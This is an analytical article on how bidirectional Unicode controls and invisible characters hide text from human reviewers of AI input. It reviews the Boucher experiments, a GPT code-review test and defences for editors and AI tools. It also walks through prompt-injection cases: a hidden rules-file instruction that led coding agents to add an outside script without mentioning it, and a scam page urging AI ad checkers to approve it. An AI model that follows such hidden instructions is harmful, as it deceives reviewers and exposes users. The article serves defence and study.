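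Each sentence received zero to five changes of one kind, with zero as the baseline. The researchers queried the model repeatedly to find the changes that did the most damage. The search took about seven minutes per sentence for the main translation model. The results therefore apply to text tuned against a particular model, and a stray control character in an ordinary document would probably do much less harm.

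The way changes were counted also favors reordering over invisible characters. An invisible character counted as one change, and so did a reordering, although each reordering inserted ten characters. The results for "one change" therefore compare unequal amounts of tampering.

Translation quality fell as the number of changes rose. In a test of 500 sentences, reordering produced translations that differed from the correct ones by the most characters, and it also slowed the translator down the most. Tests of 20 sentences each on Google's and Microsoft's translation services gave similar results, and sentences tuned against one service also worsened the other's translations.

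The most quoted result on toxic comments is a drop of up to 75% in the performance of IBM's classifier. The test used 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions, altered in ways that left the insults unchanged for a human reader. The 75% figure covers reorderings, look-alike letters and deletions together, so it is an upper limit for the effect of reordering alone.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models (IBM's classifier, the one that labelled names and the one that identified emotions), but reordering harmed all three. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenisers probably ignored the invisible characters. This explanation fits the name and emotion models, which belong to the BERT family, because BERT's usual cleaning step deletes those characters. That step also deletes direction controls but leaves the letters in stored order, so the order of the letters probably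 caused the harm in these two models, and the controls themselves may have had no effect.

Some experiments tried to make the model give a chosen answer, which seems closer to giving it instructions. With five changes, the best method got the sentence-comparison model to return the chosen label in 80.0% of cases. About a third of cases would have succeeded with no changes, because there were only three possible labels and the chosen one was sometimes already correct. The best results were 90.2% for names and 79.2% for emotions. The test for names was lenient, since a single piece of the output with the chosen label counted as a success.

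Making a classifier output a chosen label is still different from making it obey an instruction. The researchers found changes that happened to tip the model towards the label "contradiction", but the altered sentences did not ask for that label. None of the eight models was built to take instructions from its text, so the experiments could not have measured whether a model would obey them.

The account number is an exception because the sentence makes sense with the digits in either order. The translation, "Envoyer de l'argent au compte 4321", matched the stored text, but the reader saw account 1234.

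The sentence is an instruction to send money, but the software only translated it. The example shows that a language system can output the stored number as ordinary text, with no sign of the override. An AI agent with access to a bank account would presumably also use 4321, but that is a guess about a different kind of system. Boucher and colleagues offer the sentence as an illustration and give no success rate for it.

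### Program code stored backwards

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* tested three OpenAI chat models on 300 programming problems. For each problem, the models read a description and a JavaScript solution, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the code matched the description. For the reordering test, the researchers stored some or all of the code backwards, with overrides meant to make it display normally. They used five levels of reversal, from a fifth of the code to all of it, which gave 1,500 questions per model.

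| Share of the code stored backwards | GPT-3.5, June 2023: "Yes" | GPT-3.5, January 2024: "Yes" | GPT-4o, May 2024: "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 72.7% | 46.3% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 54.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| 60% | 47.3% | 34.3% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 2.3% |
| Total for reordered code | 656 of 1,500 | 496 of 1,500 | 12 of 1,500 |

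The study counts every "Yes" as correct, because each solution matched its description before the researchers changed it. This is a serious weakness, since a program that answered "Yes" to everything would get a perfect score, and the test included no mismatched pairs to expose it. For the same reason, the 100% scores on unaltered code don't distinguish a model that understands JavaScript from one that tends to answer "Yes".

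There is also a good case for answering "No". The screen shows a working solution, but the file contains code spelt backwards, which a computer would normally reject. The researchers accept that their changes may stop code from running, and say they did not want to test this. But they asked the models whether "the provided code" matched the description, and the models were given the backwards version.

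With all the code reversed, the two GPT-3.5 versions said "Yes" in 16% and 22% of cases. A model guessing at random would say "Yes" about half the time, which suggests that these models were not simply guessing.

GPT-4o tended to answer "No" however the researchers altered the code. It answered "Yes" to 12 of the 1,500 reordered samples, 15 of those with invisible characters, 14 of those with deletions and 10 of those with look-alike letters. It could probably read more of the look-alike samples than its answers suggest, because such code is fairly easy to read and both versions of GPT-3.5, an older and generally weaker model, answered "Yes" to more than 1,000 of them.

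The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has a fixed safeguard that detects special characters and returns "No". But they also say that their design cannot establish why it answered as it did, so the safeguard is only one possible explanation. A model that took the question literally could give the same answers, since a look-alike letter in the wrong place also breaks a program. Either way, the result of 12 out of 1,500 is a poor measure of how well GPT-4o reads reordered code. For someone using a model to check unfamiliar code, "No" may be the more useful answer.

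The study bases its confidence scores on the probability that the model gave its answer, but it scores every "No" as −100. The average therefore drops when more answers change to "No", however sure the model was, so it doesn't reliably measure confidence. For GPT-4o it falls to about −18%, which cannot be a probability.

A person also probably would not have seen normal code. According to the paper's description, the researchers placed a right-to-left override at each end of the reversed stretch. Under the Unicode rules, a second override does not close the first, so any code after it on the same line would also run from right to left. The effect also stops at a line break, and programs usually take up several lines. Unless the researchers' software departed from the description, some samples would have looked scrambled. This does not affect the models' answers, because the models received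 the stored characters, but it weakens the claim that a human reviewer would notice nothing.

A better test would pair half the samples with the wrong description, so that a model could not score well by always agreeing or always refusing. It would also ask the model to explain what the code does and give credit for pointing out hidden characters in the file. Far stronger models have since replaced all three that were tested, so repeating the old test on them without these changes would add little.

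### No published test of obedience

No published experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether they obey an instruction that bidirectional control characters disguise from a human reader. Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, included directional overrides in tests of seven open models, but measured whether the models answered requests they should have refused. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* dropped reordering before testing any spam filter, and Devansh only asked chat models to predict the output of a reordered program.

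Other researchers have measured obedience with different kinds of text:

| Work | Text given to the model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Boucher and colleagues | Mostly letters stored out of order | Quality of translations and labels |
| *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* | Code stored backwards | Whether the model says the code matches its description |
| Graves | Instructions in invisible characters | Obedience |
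| Khodayari and colleagues | Instructions found on web pages, without added direction controls | Obedience |

The missing experiment would use an instruction with its letters in ordinary order and direction controls around or inside it. Researchers may have skipped it because invisible characters, which leave nothing on the screen, seem like a more impressive way to hide text.

Without a test, the best guess is that a model would follow an instruction containing bidirectional controls about as often as it follows the same words without them, because in most cases it receives the same sentence with a few extra tokens. Those tokens might lower the rate by splitting a familiar word or by leading the model to treat the text as suspicious, as special characters may have done with GPT-4o. There is less reason to expect them to raise the rate, unless a filter in front of the model failed to recognise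 the altered text.

Even without controls, models seldom follow an injected instruction in a single summary. When Khodayari and colleagues supplied pages as plain text, the medium, large and commercial models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions, less than half the rate for small models. Commercial models also pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of all runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. A person relying on a commercial model would sometimes be warned about text they had overlooked, but usually would not.

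Because the rates are low, researchers would need many runs to detect a difference. By a standard statistical calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% requires about 1,100 runs in each condition. The web study had 1,300 plain-text runs spread over 13 models, which is about enough to compare average rates between conditions but far too few to draw conclusions about any one model.

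The instructions could be as harmless as those in Graves's trivia questions, and each would appear with and without its bidirectional control characters. The experiment would also need human readers to test whether the reordering hid anything, since testing a model alone could only show that it obeys reordered text.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Some incident reports mention direction controls, and one, Karliner's *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (2025), can give the impression that someone has already used them to hide orders from a reviewer. Karliner, writing for the company Pillar Security, described an attack called the "Rules File Backdoor" on these two popular AI coding tools. Rules files give coding agents their project instructions, and developers often copy them from public collections.

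Karliner prepared a harmless-looking rules file that contained a hidden instruction. When asked for a simple web page, Cursor's agent produced one that loaded a script from an outside site, and its reply did not mention the script. Karliner showed the same attack on GitHub Copilot. The hidden text was also invisible on the GitHub page where colleagues approve proposed changes, so they would have missed it.

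The report lists "zero-width joiners, bidirectional text markers, and other invisible characters" as ways to hide text, but its account of the demonstration does not mention bidirectional markers. According to that account, invisible characters encoded the entire payload, so none of the instruction's letters appeared on the screen, an effect that reordering text can't produce.

Karliner does not name the characters that carried the instruction, but the page's only two references suggest they were tag characters. One is an encyclopedia article about the Unicode tag block, and the other is Rehberger's post about the ASCII Smuggler tool. The reference list also contains an invisible request, written in tag characters after the title of Rehberger's post, for twenty evil emoji and a joke about getting hacked.

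Someone could in principle use two direction controls as the ones and zeros of a code, as Graves did with zero-width characters. Karliner's list might refer to something like that. But the message would be hidden because its characters are invisible, and the model would have to decode it. The case would therefore belong with tag characters and would not be evidence about reordering.

Pillar Security reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and on 6 March it said that the risk was the users' responsibility. It kept to that position on 8 March, after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. Pillar reported the problem to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

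Those replies are reasonable for the generated code, since anyone who read the web page's code could see the added script. They are not reasonable for the rules file, because a reviewer can't check an instruction that the software doesn't display. GitHub seems to have accepted part of this point. On 1 May 2025 it added a warning on github.com for files that contain hidden Unicode text, but this doesn't help someone who opens the file in an editor without a similar feature.

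The report is good evidence that coding agents could follow invisible instructions in early 2025. Karliner doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so the report is little help in estimating how often they did. It describes a demonstration by a company that offers a scanner for such files, and it mentions no victims.

### An override on a live scam page

A better candidate for real use comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025 it found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained instructions for AI systems that vet adverts to approve it. The page's creator had tried 24 injections, labelled as layers in the code and hidden or disguised in various ways, including with a right-to-left override.

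It is unclear from the published details whether the page disguised the instruction on the screen or in the file. Unit 42 says that the override makes an instruction look harmless or meaningless on the screen while the stored text keeps its meaning, which is the arrangement that could fool a human reviewer. But the description attached to a screenshot of the code includes what looks like a garbled word spelt backwards, which suggests that at least part of the text may have been scrambled in the file and readable on the screen. That would fit with Unit 42's grouping of the method with look-alike letters and split-up commands, which it says attackers use to get past simple filters.

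There is also no evidence that the override had any effect. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an advert checker in use. Even if this one had succeeded, the page repeated the same demand in so many forms that it would be hard to tell which one worked. The attacker tried 24 injections at once, and so probably didn't know which would work.

Overrides also seem to be rare in Unit 42's wider data. In its chart of the ways attackers word or disguise their instructions, social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, accounts for 85.2%, and tricks with data formats account for 7.0%. Instructions in several languages, split commands and garbled text make up another 5.7%. Overrides can only be in the remaining 2.1%, which covers everything else.

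### How people hide instructions on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injected instructions, of which 4,608 were in the parts of a page that a browser normally displays. When they opened those pages in a browser in January 2026, they found 2,703 instructions hidden by the page's design and 236 visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load.

| How the page hid the instruction | Instructions |
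|---|---|
| Text and background in similar colours | 2,397 |
| Another element covering the text | 1,860 |
| Text outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny type | 1,358 |
| An element of almost no width or height | 851 |
| Display or visibility switched off | 281 |
| Text clipped or masked | 108 |
| Text placed behind other layers | 29 |
| Fully transparent text | 20 |
| Text moved far off the page | 20 |

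The numbers add up to more than 2,703 because many pages combined several methods, most often small type, matching colours and a covering element. The table has no row for direction controls, which the researchers did not look for.

The figures still give a rough upper limit on the number of reordered instructions. A reordered instruction whose stored words were intact could have matched the search and been classed as visible, unless the page also hid it in another way. Any such cases would therefore be among the 236, or 8% of the instructions that the researchers could still check. Most of the 236 are probably ordinary visible text. The limit does not cover instructions stored backwards or those with a control in the middle of a phrase, because the search would have missed them.

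Reordering text with bidirectional control characters is of little use on a web page. A site owner can hide a sentence with one line of CSS, while an override leaves a row of strange letters that a visitor might ask about. The most common methods in the table all hide the text.

Most of the people who write these instructions also have no reviewer to deceive. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, is meant to disrupt automated readers, for example by asking for random numbers. Another 4,093 are meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to reveal that a visitor is an AI. A site owner with such aims may hide the text only to keep the page tidy. Only 48 instructions promote a job candidate, a use much closer to cases where a recruiter checks a CV before a model does. The web figures are therefore weak evidence about settings where a person approves the text first.

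Estimates of how visible the instructions are also depend on how researchers collect examples. In Unit 42's data, plain visible text was the most common way of delivering an injection, at 37.8%. Automatic counts can also include false matches, because text about prompt injection looks a lot like prompt injection. Google scanned the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and found many of its early matches in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about half of their 31,206 matches.

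Such attempts may be increasing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a finding by Google that malicious injections, whatever the hiding method, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for direction controls in rules files, emails or CVs. A count would matter most there, because a person is more likely to read the text before a model does, and plain text has no CSS to hide a sentence.

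## Detecting and neutralising direction controls

Deleting invisible tag characters from a text also deletes the message they carry. For example, it would leave only the two brackets in the file that Language Log linked to. A reordered message consists of ordinary letters or digits, which remain when software deletes the direction controls. If software deletes the override in front of the stored account number 4321, the model still receives 4321.

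Removing direction controls helps when the reviewer sees the same cleaned text that the model receives. For example, an override can make the stored digits 4321 appear as 1234. Without the override, the screen shows 4321, and a reviewer who expected 1234 can object. If the text is cleaned only after the review, the reviewer has already approved 1234. Boucher and colleagues suggest stripping the controls when a program displays text to its user. It is probably safest to make one cleaned copy, show it to the reviewer and pass the same copy to the model, while keeping the original in case someone needs to investigate it.

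Stripping is one of several possible measures, and most of them have a cost for people who write in Arabic, Hebrew or Persian.

| Measure | Effect on reordered text | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Making controls visible | Shows the reviewer that a control is there | Clutters honest text and can spoil its order |
| Warning | Prompts a closer look | Readers ignore warnings they see often |
| Rejecting unclosed controls | Keeps a control in a comment from disturbing the code outside | Misses closed controls and rejects some honest files |
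| Removing overrides only | Stops reversed letters and digits | Leaves isolates, which can swap words |
| Removing all controls | Stops every reordering that needs a control | Honest mixed text can display in the wrong order |
| Converting to display order | Gives the model the order on the screen | Gives the model Hebrew and Arabic backwards |
| Rendering followed by OCR | Gives the model what a person sees | Misreads some ordinary text |

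Only rendering also deals with web pages that set the order with HTML or CSS, where a scan finds no controls.

### Why honest text contains direction controls

An Arabic sentence that mentions the programming language C++ may need a left-to-right mark. The two plus signs stand between a Latin letter and an Arabic one, so they take the direction of the Arabic paragraph and end up on the wrong side of the C. In this example, capitals stand for Arabic letters and small letters for Latin ones:

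```
Stored:          LEARN c++ TODAY
Displayed:       YADOT ++c NRAEL
With the mark:   YADOT c++ NRAEL
```

The writer puts the mark after the second plus sign so that the plus signs have left-to-right characters on both sides. Deleting the mark still leaves the model with the wording "c++", but it makes the sentence display incorrectly for human readers.

The damage can be worse than a garbled name. Leroy and Davis (2024), in *Unicode Source Code Handling*, a Unicode technical standard on program code, give an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". It starts and ends with a company name in Latin letters, and a right-to-left directional embedding puts it in the correct order on a left-to-right page:

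```
Stored:              youtube IS A SUBSIDIARY OF google
With the controls:   google FO YRAIDISBUS A SI youtube
Without them:        youtube FO YRAIDISBUS A SI google
```

Removing the controls here creates the kind of mismatch between displayed and stored text that cleaning was supposed to prevent. A reader of Arabic, starting from the right, now reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube, while the model receives the correct sentence from the stored text.

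The remedy is to show the reviewer the cleaned text with the right base direction. Software can't always detect this direction, because the usual method looks at the first letter, which is Latin here. For Arabic and Hebrew, the program therefore needs the paragraph's direction as well as the cleaned characters.

### Removing some or all of the controls

Removing only the overrides would prevent the backwards account number, and few honest writers need them. But isolates can still swap whole words, which is why Solidity's partial ban failed to stop Trojan Source.

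Even right-to-left marks can make code misleading. Leroy and Davis give a line of Rust in which these marks surround the operator `<<` and make it appear as its mirror image, `>>`. The line seems to shift a number eight bits to the right but actually shifts it eight bits to the left. For a small whole number, this means multiplying by 256 instead of dividing by it. A filter that allows the marks because Arabic writers need them would let this line through.

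Removing all twelve controls closes these routes, but ordinary Hebrew letters can make a line misleading without any controls. Another of Leroy and Davis's examples is a loop in the language Ada that appears to run from alef, the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet, to tav, the last. The file has the two letters in the opposite order, so the range is empty and the loop never runs.

Many cleaning programs remove other invisible characters along with the direction controls, which can change what the model reads. Persian uses a zero-width character inside some words to keep two letters from joining. As Leroy and Davis explain, the Persian word for "update" becomes the name Behrooz if a program deletes that character. The reviewer and the model would then see the same text, but it would contain the wrong word.

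For a team that works only in English, these problems hardly arise, and removing or rejecting every direction control is probably the best policy. Boucher and Anderson suggest that programmers who need a control in a program's output write it as an escape sequence, a short code in visible characters that the program converts when it runs. This works well in source code but not in ordinary documents, where nothing converts the code back. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for a Unicode working group, therefore warns against requiring escape sequences in plain text or in Markdown, a simple way to format text. That warning also applies to the instruction files that coding agents read, which are usually written in Markdown.

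### Making controls visible

A reviewer can sometimes find a direction control without special software. According to Boucher and Anderson, the cursor typically jumps from place to place when someone moves it through a reordered line with the arrow keys. They suspect that most developers reviewing large amounts of code don't pay enough attention to notice the jumps, so an editor that displays the controls is more dependable.

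If an editor puts a label where a control is stored, it also has to decide whether the control should still reorder the text. Davis and colleagues proposed that the label should behave like an ordinary neutral symbol, which cancels the reordering. Leroy and Davis later recommended that the control keep its effect. The account number comes out differently under the two policies:

```
Control cancelled:      Send money to account [RLO]4321
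Control still active:   Send money to account [RLO]1234
```

Cancelling the control is better for a reviewer who wants to know what a model will read, because the screen then shows the number as it is stored. If the control stays active, the reviewer has to know what the label means and work out the stored number.

But cancelling direction controls harms legitimate text, and would reverse the meaning of the sentence about YouTube for an Arabic reader. Davis and colleagues also found an online Rust editor that showed each invisible mark as a dot. The dots had no direction of their own, so the code went back to the wrong order that the marks had corrected. An editor could avoid this harm by cancelling controls only in files without right-to-left letters, where no legitimate text depends on them.

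Leroy and Davis reject ignoring the bidirectional algorithm and drawing every character from left to right in stored order, because this makes Arabic illegible or worse. In their example, a string drawn this way looks like a badly shaped "welcome", but it reads "forbidden father" when the program prints it properly.

The labels should also be readable without cluttering the text. Leroy and Davis suggest a small arrow for the marks, which may be common in a file, and a more prominent abbreviation such as RLO for the rarer controls that open and close a stretch of text. They prefer abbreviations to code point numbers, which few people can read.

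### Warnings and unclosed controls

A warning doesn't change the text, so it breaks nothing. Its value depends on how often it is a false alarm. In GitHub's search of public code for unclosed controls, 98.8% of the results were false alarms, mainly because real attacks were so rare. But the search flagged fewer than eight commits per million, which is a light burden for reviewers.

Boucher and Anderson likewise say the result does not mean a check in a compiler or code viewer would often be wrong. Some of the false alarms came from controls at the start of file paths or in text patterns for translated software. They suspect most came from tools that inserted controls incorrectly and could be fixed.

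If software warned about every direction control in any document, instead of only unclosed ones in code, warnings would appear much more often, especially in Arabic and Hebrew text. People who see a warning on every page are likely to stop reading it.

For source code, Boucher and Anderson prefer rejecting unclosed direction controls to banning all of them. This protects the code outside a comment but not the text inside it. For example, an override that closes right after an account number still makes 4321 display as 1234.

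A strict check for closing characters can also reject files that follow Unicode's own guidance. Leroy and Davis describe a procedure that adds controls to source code so that it displays properly even in an email or a terminal. The procedure opens an isolate at the start of some comments that contain right-to-left text. If the comment runs to the end of the line, the procedure deliberately leaves the isolate open, because its effect stops there anyway and a closing character could cause trouble when someone edits the line.

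### Converting text to display order

All the measures so far keep the stored order and try to help the person. Boucher and colleagues instead propose running the bidirectional algorithm on the text and saving the result, so that the stored order matches what the person sees. A model would then receive account 1234.

This works for English but fails on ordinary Hebrew. Capitals stand for Hebrew letters here, and the line has no direction controls:

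```
Stored:                 THE PRICE IS 100
Displayed:              100 SI ECIRP EHT
Stored after converting: 100 SI ECIRP EHT
```

Converting text to left-to-right display order before passing it to a model would protect English readers but damage every legitimate Hebrew document. Where a Hebrew reader sees "the price is 100", the model would receive the number first, followed by words spelt backwards. The Unicode Consortium prescribes storing text in logical order, the order in which it is read, so nearly all the Hebrew a model was trained on will have been stored that way.

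A program can't reliably repair the damage by working backwards from the display. Davis and colleagues give the example of a short name displayed as the letter a, the digits 2 and 1, and the Hebrew letter alef. Three different stored sequences produce exactly that display.

Converting only lines that contain no right-to-left characters apart from the controls would be safer. People read such lines from left to right, so the display order is also the reading order. Lines with Hebrew or Arabic would need another measure.

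### Rendering followed by OCR

Boucher and colleagues tested a more general defence that did not require retraining the model. A program draws the text as an image, reads the image with OCR and gives the result to the model. They tried this on sentences they had altered to mislead their main English-to-French translation model, 500 for each technique. The defence stopped every attack that used reordering, invisible characters or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alike letters.

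Using OCR lowered the baseline translation score by 6.2% because the OCR program sometimes misread unaltered text. The score was measured by BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference version. A misread character matters little in a casual email, but it can turn one account number into another or change what a line of code does.

The perfect result on reordering may be due as much to the conversion of text into images as to OCR. According to the researchers, a Python program resolved the control characters before drawing each sentence. If so, the letters were already in display order when the OCR program processed them. The OCR program had also been tuned to the font used in the images, which made the task easier than reading real documents, where the font can vary.

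All the test sentences were in English, so the experiment didn't measure how much accuracy OCR would lose in Hebrew or Arabic. In those languages the software also has to recover the stored order, sometimes by guessing, as with the name that has three possible stored sequences. Boucher and colleagues expected better OCR to reduce the loss, which seems likely for English, especially now that many models read images directly. But better letter recognition can't recover an order that the image doesn't determine.

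### Deciding which controls belong

Legitimate and deceptive texts use the same control characters, so a reviewer who finds one has to work out why it is there. A practical test is to display the line with and without the control and see whether the control helps a competent reader recover the stored order, as a legitimate one does, or makes that harder.

| Case | Stored | With the control | Without it |
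|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in an Arabic sentence | `LEARN c++[LRM] TODAY` | `YADOT c++ NRAEL` | `YADOT ++c NRAEL` |
| Closed isolate around a Hebrew name on an English page | `[FSI]SARAH[PDI] - 3 reviews` | `HARAS - 3 reviews` | `3 - HARAS reviews` |
| Unclosed override in an all-English file | `Send money to account [RLO]4321` | `Send money to account 1234` | `Send money to account 4321` |

The mark in the Arabic sentence should stay. It is next to a place where right-to-left and left-to-right text meet, and removing it puts the plus signs on the wrong side.

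The isolate around the name should also stay. Many websites insert names that users type, and the programmer can't know which script a name will be in. Without the isolate, the number of reviews moves to the far side of Sarah's name. The isolate closes straight after the name, so it doesn't affect the rest of the page.

The override needs an explanation before anyone acts on the line, because the file has no right-to-left text to correct and the override changes the order of the digits. The reason may be innocent, such as a security test sample or a faulty tool. Deleting the override is not enough to make the line safe, because both the reviewer and the model would then read 4321, which could be the attacker's account. Somebody has to confirm the number with the person who is owed the money.

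Software could do much of this sorting in English files by comparing the displayed order with the stored order and reporting only the lines where they differ. It would ignore a left-to-right directional embedding at the start of an English file path, one of the false alarms in GitHub's search, because that control doesn't change the displayed order.

### Compilers, editors and code-hosting sites after 2021

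Boucher and Anderson report that compiler makers responded to Trojan Source in different ways. GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, now warns by default about misused direction controls. Rust's compiler reports an error when it finds a control not written as an escape sequence. LLVM, another compiler project, put the check in a separate tool called clang-tidy because of concerns about performance, so the check protects only developers who run that tool.

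Visual Studio Code now makes direction controls visible by default. Emacs highlights text that seems to use them maliciously. Among code-hosting sites, Bitbucket displays the controls as code points, and GitLab displays them along with possible look-alike letters.

GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) advised developers to open an affected file in an editor that reveals the controls, and said they could ignore the warning if the controls were intentional and not malformed. This leaves the decision to the reviewer, which is sensible for a site with users in many languages, but it helps less when the person vouching for the controls is the one who added them.

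Unicode's working group concentrated on how editors display code. Leroy and Davis recommend that an editor first divide each line into its parts, such as names, operators and comments, and display those parts in a fixed order. It then applies the bidirectional algorithm separately inside each part. The comparison with a Hebrew variable name would come out like this:

```
Stored:                    x + TAV == 1
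As plain text:             x + 1 == VAT
With the parts in order:   x + VAT == 1
```

The Hebrew name still reads from right to left, but it no longer moves the number to the wrong side of the comparison. An unclosed control in a comment also can't affect how the code after it is displayed. Microsoft's Visual Studio uses nearly the same method, and Visual Studio Code has done so since version 1.66.

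Leroy and Davis say tools should not prohibit direction controls, since programmers need them to correctly display text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. They suggest that tools warn when a control's effect crosses from one part of the code into another. Software can conform to the Unicode Standard without following this advice, because their document is a separate, optional standard.

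The advice also helps less with text for language models. A control can still rearrange the words inside a comment, because the editor treats the whole comment as one part of the line. An instruction file in prose has no operators or variable names to keep in place, so an editor has little structure to work with.

Some projects also rely on their own checks. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, discusses its checks in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). When a reader pointed out that GitHub had just started warning about hidden characters, the maintainer replied that this didn't help with curl's problem. GitHub told the maintainer on the day of the post that it was working on a fix.

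### What AI tools do with these characters

Toolmakers now treat invisible characters as a risk to language models as well as to compilers. In May 2025, GitHub introduced its warning about hidden Unicode text and said that such characters can make code appear one way and be interpreted another way, "especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025). It again advised users to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and check that they are needed.

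In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter to its MCP server, the program through which AI tools read and manage projects on GitHub. The filter cleans issues, pull requests and comments, which outsiders can often write, before a model reads them. It removes tag characters and eleven of the twelve direction controls, leaving only the Arabic letter mark. Anthropic's Claude Code action, which lets people call on Claude in a GitHub discussion, also strips invisible characters from what the model reads.

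Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, documentation from a security company, describes an even broader filter. The company's MCP server removes all twelve direction controls, zero-width characters and everything else in Unicode's format category from every tool result. This is reasonable for short technical records in English. If the records contained Persian, removing a zero-width character could change the word for "update" into the name Behrooz.

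These filters defend well against instructions in tag characters because they delete the instruction. They help much less with reordered text, since a person reading the original comment on a website may still see it rearranged.

*Add Unicode hardening to markdown sanitization functions* (2026), a change proposed in February to GitHub's system for running AI agents, is meant to protect against text reordering through right-to-left overrides and Trojan Source attacks, as well as against zero-width characters and look-alike letters. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, wrote part of the change. A step that cleans overrides from text protects human reviewers only if they see the cleaned text.

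LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, comes closer to this. LangChain's *sanitize control chars* documents a function for untrusted text such as error messages, settings files and tool output. It deletes invisible characters and direction controls, and replaces any remaining control or format characters with spaces. The company's stated concerns include text that corrupts the user's terminal and text that inserts false lines into prompts. By default, the function also removes line breaks, so it suits short messages better than whole documents. If an agent shows its user the same cleaned message it sends to the model, an account number stored as 4321 will be 4321 for both.
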